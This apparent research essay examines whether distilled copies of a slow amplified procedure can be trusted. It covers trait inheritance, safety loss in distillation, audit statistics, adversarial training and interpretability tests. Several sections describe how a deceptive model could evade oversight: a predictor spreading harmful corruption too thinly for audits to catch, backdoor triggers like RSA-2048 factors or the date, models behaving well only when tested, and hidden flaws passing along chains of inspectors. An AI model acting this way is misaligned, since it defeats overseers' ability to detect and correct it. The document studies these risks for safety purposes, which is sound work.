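Both results came from training on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A student that saw only the numbers the teacher had produced needed 50 times as much data to pick up the French habit, which reached 8.5% by the end of training. The 2018 version of iterated amplification trained X only on final answers, which pass on such habits more weakly than probabilities do. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass letter-counting skill to a model from another family, but that student did no better than its control.

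Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closest to the case that matters for safety. They trained teachers to give harmful advice or critiques on medicine or sports, then had them respond to harmless prompts on many topics. Another model removed any response that looked unsafe, and the researchers trained students on the rest. On medical and sports questions, the original Llama model gave fluent but harmful answers 6.7% of the time, the teachers 83.3% and the students 57.6%. When the teachers responded to math problems instead, the students' rate was 25.6%.

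A student can pick up harmful behavior from a teacher that didn't write the training text. Some students trained on the correct reference solutions to the math problems, with the teacher supplying only its probabilities for each token, and they still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

A filter that checks the answers tests for the desired behavior X, and in these experiments the unwanted trait Y got past it, as Yudkowsky feared. But the researchers had deliberately given every teacher that trait, so the students acquired it by copying their teachers accurately. None of the studies showed a copy of a good slow procedure developing a bad aim by itself.

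The students also ended up less harmful than their teachers. Students trained with the broad prompts picked up about two thirds of the teacher's increase in harmful answers over the original model's 6.7%, and those trained with math problems picked up about a quarter. If every round started from a clean model and passed on the same share, a fifth of the increase would remain after four rounds with the broad prompts, and less than 1% with math. Nobody has tested this over several rounds, and the decline would not hold if something in each round strengthened the trait, as H's weakness for flattery does in the earlier example.

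Inheritance can also help an investigator. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that students admitted to a teacher's hidden trait more often than the teacher did, though much of this advantage disappeared when student and teacher had different base models.

### Does safe behavior survive copying?

The reverse experiment starts with a safe teacher and measures how much of its safety the student keeps. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They wanted the students to refuse as reliably as the teacher, which gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students became less safe after training,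 though the change in one of them, Llama, could have been due to chance.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same family, using everyday instructions that had nothing to do with safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student complied with. The two studies used different tests, so only the changes are comparable.

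| Study | Student | Training answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Responses to harmful prompts | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Responses to harmful prompts | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Responses to harmful prompts | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Everyday answers | 12.2% | 39.8% |
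| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Everyday answers | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Everyday answers | 17.7% | 30.8% |

Distillation changed some of these students' qualities much more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemma's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 61% to 53%, while its unsafe answers more than quadrupled. In Budathoki and colleagues' study, the students got better at following ordinary instructions but worse at refusing harmful ones. We therefore can't assume that distillation gives the protection Yudkowsky would expect from a slightly duller Christiano.

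The causes seem mundane. Zhang and colleagues found that about a third of o1-mini's responses carefully discussed the edge of a harmful subject instead of plainly refusing. They suspect the students learned to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. When they removed these responses from the training data, two of the three students ended up safer than they had started.

In the other study, the results depended a good deal on formatting. Chat models normally receive messages with special markers around each one. When the inputs to both teacher and student included these markers during training, Gemma's compliance on another test of harmful requests rose from 16% to 51%. Without them it rose only to 19%, although Budathoki and colleagues used the markers when testing both versions. Training Gemma on the same data with the markers but without a teacher raised compliance to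 53%, so distillation wasn't always the cause.

Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. According to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 identified risky content about 2% less accurately than the models they were built on, and extra safety training more than made up the loss. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 itself had a safety training stage and that no such stage is documented for the distilled models. The loss may therefore have occurred because the developer left out that stage, rather than because of distillation itself.

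Distillation can make some behavior less safe and other behavior safer. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes about twice as often as ordinary chat models on neutral prompts (10.5% against 4.9%), but leaked private information less often. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the safety gap between teacher and student did not shrink in step with the teacher's size, so using a bigger teacher is not a remedy.

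None of these students needed an aim of its own to become dangerous. They stopped refusing some harmful requests, which would be a failure of competence by Christiano's standard. A developer can detect this kind of failure by asking harmful questions and counting how many the model answers, though this would miss a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test. The failure may also be easy to repair. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three of their training methods brought harmful answers back close to the original level.

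## How much can comparing answers prove?

The most direct way to check a fast copy is to rerun the slow procedure on a random sample of questions and compare the answers. This measures how closely the copy's answers match the slow procedure's, and the developer doesn't need to know how the copy works.

### The rule of three

Suppose the copy and the slow procedure disagree on a share p of questions. The chance that N randomly chosen questions show no disagreement is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So a developer who checks N questions and finds no mismatch can conclude, with 95% confidence, that

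mismatch rate < 3/N.

If N comparisons turn up no mismatches, they support an upper bound of about 3/N on the true mismatch rate, because a higher rate would give that result less than one time in 20. It therefore takes about 300 comparisons without a mismatch to support a rate below 1%, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million. A single mismatch raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

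Even a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer may be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with that chance, asked a million questions a day, gives one harmful answer a day on average.

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a stricter standard, no failures at all while the model is in use. If n tests found none, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

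m / (m + n + 1).

After three million tests without a failure, the next three million uses carry a 50% risk of failure. Reducing that risk to 1% takes about 99 tests for every use, which is more work than answering everything with the slow procedure. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it allows only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. If people can survive a first failure and damage takes two, Hubinger estimates that the risk is roughly the square of the original figure, so nine tests per use would reduce it to 1%.

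### What an audit costs

Suppose one run of the slow procedure takes 500 times as much work as one answer from the copy, and the developer audits 1% of questions. Every 100 questions then take 100 units of work for the copy and 500 for the single slow run, or 6 units per question instead of 1. Auditing therefore reduces the copy's advantage over the slow procedure from a factor of 500 to about 83.

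| Share audited | Cost per question (copy alone = 1) | Questions answered before three million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.1 | 15 billion |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.5 billion |
| 1% | 6 | 300 million |
| 2% | 11 | 150 million |

Christiano had hoped for a total overhead of about 20%. In his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also published, he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a project. Yudkowsky was willing to consider a slowdown closer to twentyfold. By Christiano's standard, auditing 2% of questions already adds too much overhead.

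A developer could instead audit once, before release. Three million slow runs cost as much as 1.5 billion answers from the copy, which would add only 1.5% to the cost of a service that answers 100 billion questions. But iterated amplification trains a new model every round, and each one would need its own audit. The slow procedure also involves a person, and at ten minutes a run, three million runs would take 250 people a year of full-time work. H′, the model that imitates the person, could do the work instead, but then the audit wouldn't detect any mistake that the copy had learned from H′.

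### When the slow procedure disagrees with itself

A planner who compares the same two transit designs twice may choose differently each time. Suppose the planner's slow procedure picks the first design in 70% of runs and the second in 30%. Two separate runs then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A fast copy that has learned the same 70–30 split also agrees with a slow run 58% of the time, while a copy that always picks the first design agrees 70% of the time. Counting matches would therefore favor the copy that always picks the first design, even though it doesn't reproduce the planner's uncertainty.

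To avoid this, the developer has to compare distributions of answers. Let p(A) and q(A) be the probabilities that the copy and the slow procedure give the answer A. Then

Σ(p(A) − q(A))² = Σp(A)² + Σq(A)² − 2Σp(A)q(A).

The first term on the right is how often two runs of the copy agree, the second is how often two slow runs agree, and the last is twice the rate at which the copy agrees with a slow run. For the copy with the 70–30 split, the total is 58% + 58% − 116% = 0. For the copy that always picks the first design, it is 100% + 58% − 140% = 18%. Two runs of each system per question are enough to estimate the average total over many questions, although this doubles the number of runs the audit needs.

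Squaring makes rare departures hard to detect, however. If a copy gives a disastrous answer once in 1,000 runs and otherwise follows the slow procedure, the sum of the squares is at most 0.000002.

Taking one answer per question can also make a model look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

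### A bound for one mix of questions

The 3/N bound applies only to the mix of questions that the developer sampled. Suppose the copy always fails on questions about ferries, which make up one in 10,000 questions in that mix. An audit of 3,000 questions has a 74% chance of including none of them, so the developer would probably conclude that the mismatch rate is below 0.1%. If a coastal city adopts the system and 5% of its questions concern ferries, the mismatch rate there will be at least 5%.

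If no kind of question becomes more than r times as common in a new mix, the mismatch rate can grow by at most a factor of r. Here ferry questions become 500 times as common, so the 0.1% bound rises to 50%, which is too high to be useful. The models that lost accuracy on counters with larger inputs had the same weakness. Iterated amplification also changes the mix whenever a new slow procedure asks new subquestions.

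Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

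An audit can also miss a copy like the one that favors a tunnelling firm. If the copy favored the firm in only one question in 100 million, and those questions were always about the largest contracts, an audit of three million questions would have a 97% chance of missing it.

### Yudkowsky's fourteen million samples

Yudkowsky worked out how hard it would be to expose a predictor that was cheating on purpose. As he understood Christiano's earlier idea, a developer would train a million varied predictors of human behavior, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. The developer would compare their predictions, check them against real people where they differed, and discard the predictors that did badly.

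In Yudkowsky's example, the predictors imitate a huge team whose members exchange a quadrillion messages. A dishonest predictor can do damage by replacing any of a billion of these messages with a harmful one, and it replaces each of the billion with a probability of one in a million. A run of the imitated team would then contain about 1,000 harmful messages.

Real people would never write those messages, so checking against people gives only indirect evidence. To leave some probability for the harmful message, the dishonest predictor has to rate every message a person might write 0.0001% too low. Each comparison therefore multiplies the odds that the predictor is dishonest rather than honest by 0.999999. After a million comparisons, those odds have fallen only by a factor of e, about 2.7. After seven million, they have fallen by a factor of about 1,000.

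With a million predictors, some will also gain a lead by luck. Yudkowsky estimated that a thousand of them could make gambles that put them ahead by 1,000 to 1, so the developer would need another seven million comparisons to overcome that lead, bringing the total to fourteen million. In his example, each comparison takes a person a full day, so the total would take about 38,000 years of human thought. He suspected the developer might need that many comparisons for every bad predictor.

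The calculation is closely related to the rule of three. Three million comparisons would reduce the odds by a factor of 20, which corresponds to the 5% chance of error allowed at 95% confidence.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of samples per bad predictor could be O(1), a fixed number that does not grow as the corruption becomes rarer. He called this a tricky math problem, but not very scary compared with the others, and did not describe a solution.

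Comparing the predictors' answers with one another can take far less work than auditing them at random. Suppose two copies disagree on one question in a million. Finding such a question by random audits would take a million slow runs on average. Asking both copies a million questions takes only as much work as 4,000 slow runs, and one more slow run shows which copy was wrong. But this works only if the disagreement is concentrated in a few questions and at least one copy gets them right. Yudkowsky's dishonest predictor spreads its corruption so thinly across questions that no single one reveals much.

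Imperfect copies make the problem harder. An honest but clumsy predictor that rated people's real messages 0.001% too low would lose ground ten times as fast as the dishonest one, so the developer would discard it first. Yudkowsky saw no way to make the scheme work with imperfect imitations. Christiano thought this was probably solvable too, but he had already given up on large collections of predictors for other reasons, one being that he thought a million would not be enough.

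### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some newer methods estimate rare failures from small samples by recording more than whether each answer was good or bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each question would produce a particular bad output, even if it never did so in the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a predictable way as the number of questions grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, then roughly

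−log Q(n) = c·n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that the researchers fitted to the ten riskiest questions in their sample.

For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches about −2.7 for one question in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then produce the bad output about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly not have revealed it.

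When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and kept the same mix of questions. In most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of a specific sentence, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of failure to look for.

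Angell and colleagues made failures more common by altering a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, then sampled answers from that version. To correct for the change, they counted each harmful answer x as p(x)/u(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and u(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does.

Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version gives it 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0005, the ratio of the two rates, so they add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to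 the model's parameters and a judge that recognizes harm, and it works poorly if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same way as the original.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior using only a model's responses. Their method keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the prompts produce the target behavior after four stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.003%. They used as few as 200 responses to estimate how often artificial strings of tokens make models produce extremely long or repetitive text. They warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

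These estimates would greatly reduce the work of an audit, because they use the fast copy's answers and need no slow runs if a judge can recognize the failure. They work best when a failure gives some warning, such as a small probability of it on ordinary questions or a milder form that a search can build on. A model that behaves perfectly until one particular trigger appears gives no such warning.

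### Looking for failures on purpose

Random sampling mostly tests ordinary questions. In 2018 Christiano instead favored improving a model's worst behavior through adversarial training, verification, and transparency (understanding what happens inside the model). DeepMind (2019) likewise recommended adversarial testing and formal verification, because testing on held-out data shows only average performance.

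In *adversarial training*, a person or another model searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on them. The amplified system would be the smarter overseer that Christiano relied on, and would judge which answers are catastrophic.

Failures may remain when the search stops. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 25th would then take just over a year, and the 35th more than a thousand years. Searching a thousand times as fast would uncover only about ten more failures, while many others could appear once the model is in wide use.

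In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to reject text that described injuries. People used a software tool to find harmful passages that the filter accepted, and the filter trained on those passages. Afterwards, people needed about twice as long to find a new failure, which was a real improvement, but failures were still far from impossible to find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) pointed out that even game-playing systems of superhuman strength, such as AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them.

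*Verification* tries to prove that no input causes a failure. The two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n show what this can achieve. The formula program gives F(n) = n(n + 1)/2, which is 1 for n = 1. For any larger n,

F(n − 1) + n = (n − 1)n/2 + n = n(n + 1)/2 = F(n).

So the formula grows by n at each step, as the running total does. This proves that the two programs agree for every n, which no number of sampled comparisons could do.

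Proving anything comparable about a large network is extremely hard, and someone must first write down what counts as a failure. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as that standard. The slow model would not have to run when the fast model was in use, so verification could turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. A commenter objected that worst-case guarantees might take orders of magnitude more calls to the slow model than training does. Christiano replied that the increase might be small for a property that is easy to satisfy, such as never trying to cause a catastrophe.

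### Inputs that nobody can construct

If an adversary can't produce an input, it can't test a model on that input. Christiano's example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had published when he proposed it. A model could behave well until its input contained those factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, but nobody could find them, so no adversary could have triggered the bad behavior in a test.

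Hubinger added the case of a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then a famous open problem about prime numbers. Nobody could be sure that such a proof existed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic produced one in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. Auditors can now easily test the trigger, but an audit from any earlier year would have missed it.

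A model may not need such an unusual signal. Hubinger pointed out that the date alone could help it infer whether it was still in training, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave well only during the test.

*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input rather than produce one. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano required that the adversary be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists, and that a good model be able to avoid failing on any of them. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which assume the failure they are supposed to reveal.

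Hubinger turned this into a penalty to use during training. If α is the description and x an input the model might meet in use, the penalty is

P(x fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α).

If one input in a million fits the description and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.0000009. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, as they do under Christiano's standard, so the penalty applies only to the kind of failure he most wanted to prevent.

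An amplified version of the model supplies both probabilities, so a corrupt model could corrupt its own overseer. Hubinger suggested having an older version that people still trust search back through the training record for the point where the bad behavior began, and then retraining from just before it. If the behavior persisted once it appeared, searching 1,000 saved versions would take about ten checks.

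A reader raised another danger, that a model trained against this penalty might learn to fool the overseer instead of behaving well. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He hoped to use the penalty early, before the model could deceive anyone, to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception.

The second probability in the penalty is the hardest to estimate. Nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer can't run the model on them and has to work out what the model would do from its internal computation.

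## Can we check that the copy reasons the same way inside?

A developer can read and change any number inside the fast copy's network while it runs. So it is possible, at least in principle, to test directly whether the copy follows the slow procedure, instead of only comparing their answers. The test has to establish that the copy computes the slow procedure's intermediate results and uses them in the same way.

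### Reading a result

At each layer and position, a transformer holds a vector of numbers, h, called its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts an intermediate result from h. The simplest kind multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each possible value, then picks the value with the highest score. Training the probe adjusts W but does not change the network. For σ¹³(1), the obvious result to look for is the halfway element, σ⁶(1) = 2. A researcher would run the network on thousands of questions, train the probe to predict the halfway element of each, and test it on new questions.

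If the probe succeeds, h contains enough information to identify the halfway element, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. The program that kept a running total but printed the result of the formula would pass a test like this. A large probe can also compute the halfway element itself, because h may still hold the starting element and the whole permutation. And a network that uses the cycle method might list the cycle as 1, 5, 2, 7, so a probe could find the 2 even though the network never uses it as a halfway point.

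Language models can also hold a result without using it. To name the country where the author of *Dracula* was born, a model can first identify Bram Stoker and then recall his birthplace. According to Pan and colleagues' survey, models sometimes represent the intermediate answer, here Stoker, internally. On other questions they skip it and rely on a direct association between the question and the final answer, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such associations. Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate answer but often failed to apply it, so a probe could find Stoker in a model that then got the country wrong.

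### Swapping a result

A stronger test is to change the result inside the network and see how the answer changes. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on two questions, copies the activations of one part from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. In *causal abstraction*, the researcher also predicts how the answer should change, by matching each variable in the slow procedure to a part of the network. If the match is right, swapping that part's activations changes the network's answer exactly as swapping the variable's value changes the procedure's answer.

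The eight-element permutation used earlier sends 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. It also sends 3 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 back to 3. The first question is σ¹³(1), with halfway element 2 and answer 5. The second is σ⁹(3). H splits the nine steps into four, four and one, so the halfway element is σ⁴(3) = 8, and the answer is 3.

If the 8 replaces the 2 in the first question, H would then find σ⁶(8), which is 8 because six steps go twice around a cycle of three, and then σ(8) = 4. The slow procedure would therefore give 4.

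| Network's answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 | The swapped part did not affect the answer |
| 3 | The swap carried over the second question's finished answer |
| 8 | The swap changed the starting element to 3, since σ¹³(3) = 8 |
| 4 | The network uses the part as the halfway element |

The two questions need different exponents. If the second question had been σ¹³(3), the predicted answer would have been the same as that question's own answer, and we could not have used the test to distinguish a halfway element from a finished answer.

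One swap can also give the predicted answer by luck, so researchers repeat the test on N pairs of questions and calculate the *interchange-intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (1/N) × (the number of pairs on which network and procedure agree after the swap)

A copy that used the cycle method would score badly on this test, because no part of it does the job of the halfway element. A high score would be evidence about that variable only. The network could still have found σ⁶(1) by the cycle method, so a full check would repeat the test for all six subanswers in the tree. The 2018 experiments included no such test.

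### A distilled model with known steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran such tests on small models trained by a method called CODI. Each model learns to answer either after writing out every step or after producing six vectors in place of the steps. When the model uses the vectors, training also pushes its activations just before the answer to match those that follow the written steps.

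The main task multiplies by each new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50:

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1) mod 50

For the inputs 7, 9 and 4, s₂ = 64 mod 50 = 14, and the answer is s₃ = 57 mod 50 = 7. A faithful copy would compute 14 as an intermediate step.

On these two-step problems, a linear probe could read s₂ at all six vectors with almost perfect accuracy. To test whether the models used s₂, Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same last input but different values of s₂, then swapped activations between them one position at a time. They also blocked the answer position from reading any of the six vectors or the markers around them, then unblocked one position at a time.

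| Position | Swap produced the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

A probe reads s₂ from vector 6 as easily as from vector 1, but only a swap at vector 1 changes the answer. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a result can be present without affecting the answer. However, the last column shows 28% accuracy for vector 6, compared with 3.8% when every position was blocked. Vector 6 therefore holds a partly usable copy of s₂, which the model hardly uses when the earlier vectors are available. Swapping one position at a time can miss such a backup.

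Because the paired problems had the same last input, x₃, moving the six vectors from one to the other would have had the same effect whether they held s₂ or the finished answer. Liang and Pan's other tests make it unlikely that they held the finished answer. A probe could not read x₃ from the vectors, and when they corrupted x₃, restoring the correct activations at those vectors never repaired the answer. The vectors therefore hold s₂, and the model combines it with x₃ at the end.

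On three-step problems, most of the trained models still computed both intermediate results in order. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results appeared, even when there were 31 steps. Changing the number of vectors (from 1 to 20) or layers (from 2 to 7) made little difference.

A model can skip the early steps because the arithmetic often discards information about them. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder modulo 50 sends 3, 8, 13 and seven other numbers to 30, so the result doesn't show which of them it came from. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way, and the chance that none of the last five inputs is one of those 29 is only about 1%. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model that follows only those can often get it right.

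If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no multiplier loses information and every input matters. In this case, Liang and Pan found no trace of the intermediate results. Accuracy, averaged over problems with up to 32 inputs, was 9% for a modulus of 41, compared with 44% for 50 and 91% for 48. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on all three moduli. They saw the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary tables, only some of which merged states.

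When Liang and Pan stopped training the model to write out its steps and trained it only on answers, the late intermediate results disappeared. A copy like X, which never trained on steps, may therefore lack them as well. But an ordinary three-layer transformer without the six vectors, also trained only on final answers, showed the whole sequence of results on five-step problems, while a five-layer version showed almost none of it. A developer can't predict from the training method whether a network will keep the steps, and would have to test each new copy.

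### One success among thousands of swaps

Another problem with patching a full-sized language model is the number of places to try. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had models solve grade-school math problems in writing. They then copied the activations of a single written token, at one layer, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering immediately and 84.6% in writing. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 on which the written reasoning had failed.

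That figure counts a problem as recovered if any patch worked. The researchers tried patching every token at every second layer, so a 150-token solution gives about 2,400 attempts. On average, only 18–33% of patches succeeded, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still worked, so some successes came from disturbing the model rather than from the patch's contents.

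It is also unclear what the successful patches carried. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and patches from the numbers in a calculation 13.2%, and patches from the first quarter of the solution did better than those from the last. If the patches carried partial results, one might expect numbers near the end to work best. Patches from words also led the model to write out its reasoning more often, which suggests that many of them only started it reasoning. The share of patches that work is more informative than the result of the best one. In 82% of comparisons between a problem the model had solved in writing and one it had failed, the solved problem had the higher share.

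### Matching any procedure to any network

The permutation test relied on one part of the network holding only the halfway element, but networks usually mix variables together. Suppose the sum of two units encodes the halfway element and their difference encodes something else. In one run the units are 3 and 1, and in another they are 5 and 1. To copy only the halfway element from the second run into the first, a researcher has to change the sum from 4 to 6 and keep the difference at 2, which makes the units 4 and 2. The rule that converts units into variables and back is an *alignment map*. Researchers usually train it so that the results of the swaps match the procedure's predictions as often as possible.

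Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any procedure for a task matches any network that does the task, so passing the test doesn't show which procedure the network uses. The proof relies on assumptions that large networks roughly meet, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer.

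This happens because the map can do the whole calculation itself. If every question gives different activations, the map can identify the question from them and calculate the halfway element. After the swap, it can calculate the answer that the procedure predicts and choose activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. So even a copy that used the cycle method would get a perfect score as a match for H's method.

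Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The procedure for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. A flexible map matched this procedure perfectly to untrained language models with random parameters.

It helps to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When the test sentences used names that the map had not trained on, its accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that it had memorized much of what it needed. But the map still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

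Many researchers instead allow only linear maps, like the one for sums and differences. While one of the language models was being trained, the flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start, but the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, although a small recurrent network does. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them link causally unrelated features, which made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

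Given this objection, a high score is not enough on its own, but a developer could still compare scores by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and to a rival procedure such as the cycle method. A score of 95% for H's method would be weak evidence that the copy uses that method if the cycle method scored 94%. Liang and Pan's swaps avoid the problem because they replace whole vectors and require no trained map, though a whole vector may carry more information than the variable of interest.

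These tests all need a fixed list of variables. Permutation powering has one, but the transit planner may ask about flooding for one design and about interest rates for the next. Nobody has a list that covers every question a planner might ask, so even a perfect test of this kind would not be enough to check a copy of the planner.

### Informed oversight

In Christiano's plan for looking inside the copy, which he called *informed oversight* in his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a smarter agent judges what the copy does, with enough insight into its thinking to recognize when an action serves a harmful purpose. Neither the plan nor his standard for safety requires the copy to follow the slow procedure's steps. He suggested that the copy could share weights with a second model that generates explanations. Suppose one set of layers analyzes the transit designs, and two branches use the result,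 one to recommend a design and the other to answer the overseer's questions. If the shared layers' analysis shows that a tunnel will flood, the branch that answers questions has access to that finding.

The overseer could instead reject every recommendation it doesn't understand, but that would throw away good ones. After thousands of cases, a copy may have learned that a certain kind of soil leads to floods, which no overseer could work out from the case at hand. The overseer needs to know what the copy has learned about the consequences of its recommendation, but doesn't need a full account of how the copy works.

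Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyzed a version in which the amplified system inspects the model every time the training target changes. The amplified system is then always at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than those systems if it finds a much more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thinks it must find one for the method to be practical. Even a weaker model could escape detection if hiding a bad aim is easier than detecting it.

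Each inspection also depends on the one before it. A person working with copies of Xₙ inspects Xₙ₊₁, but the reason to trust Xₙ is that a person working with copies of Xₙ₋₁ inspected it. The chain has to start with a model simple enough for people to inspect unaided. After that, any flaw that an inspection misses becomes part of the next inspector. Suppose one round in ten introduces a hidden flaw and inspections catch 90% of these flaws. A flaw then gets through in 1% of rounds, and the chance of at least one getting through in 20 rounds is about 18%. Once a flaw gets through, the 90% rate no longer applies, because the inspector has the flaw too.

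Hubinger proposes inspecting the model often enough to catch deception as it begins. He gives *myopia* as an example of an easily checked property that would rule deception out. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences.

A developer can train the explaining branch on questions with known answers, such as whether existing tunnels have flooded. The branch could learn to answer these questions well either by reporting what the shared layers have worked out or by predicting what a well-informed overseer would believe. Both methods give the same answers wherever the overseer is right, so the training data can't show which one the branch has learned. If only the copy has noticed that a new tunnel is dangerous, the first method would report the danger and the second would say that the tunnel is safe.

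Getting the first kind of branch is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano later studied separately. It is another case of underdetermination and resembles the trouble with flexible maps, because a large enough explaining branch can predict what the overseer expects to hear without using what the copy knows.

### Proofs about networks

A proof would avoid this circularity, because a simple program can check each step without relying on whoever wrote the proof. For a small enough task, trying every case amounts to a proof. There are 40,320 permutations of eight elements, so with eight starting elements and 62 exponents there are about 20 million questions. A developer could run X on all of them and settle its output fidelity at that size. With 64 elements there are about 5 × 10⁹² questions, which is too many to run.

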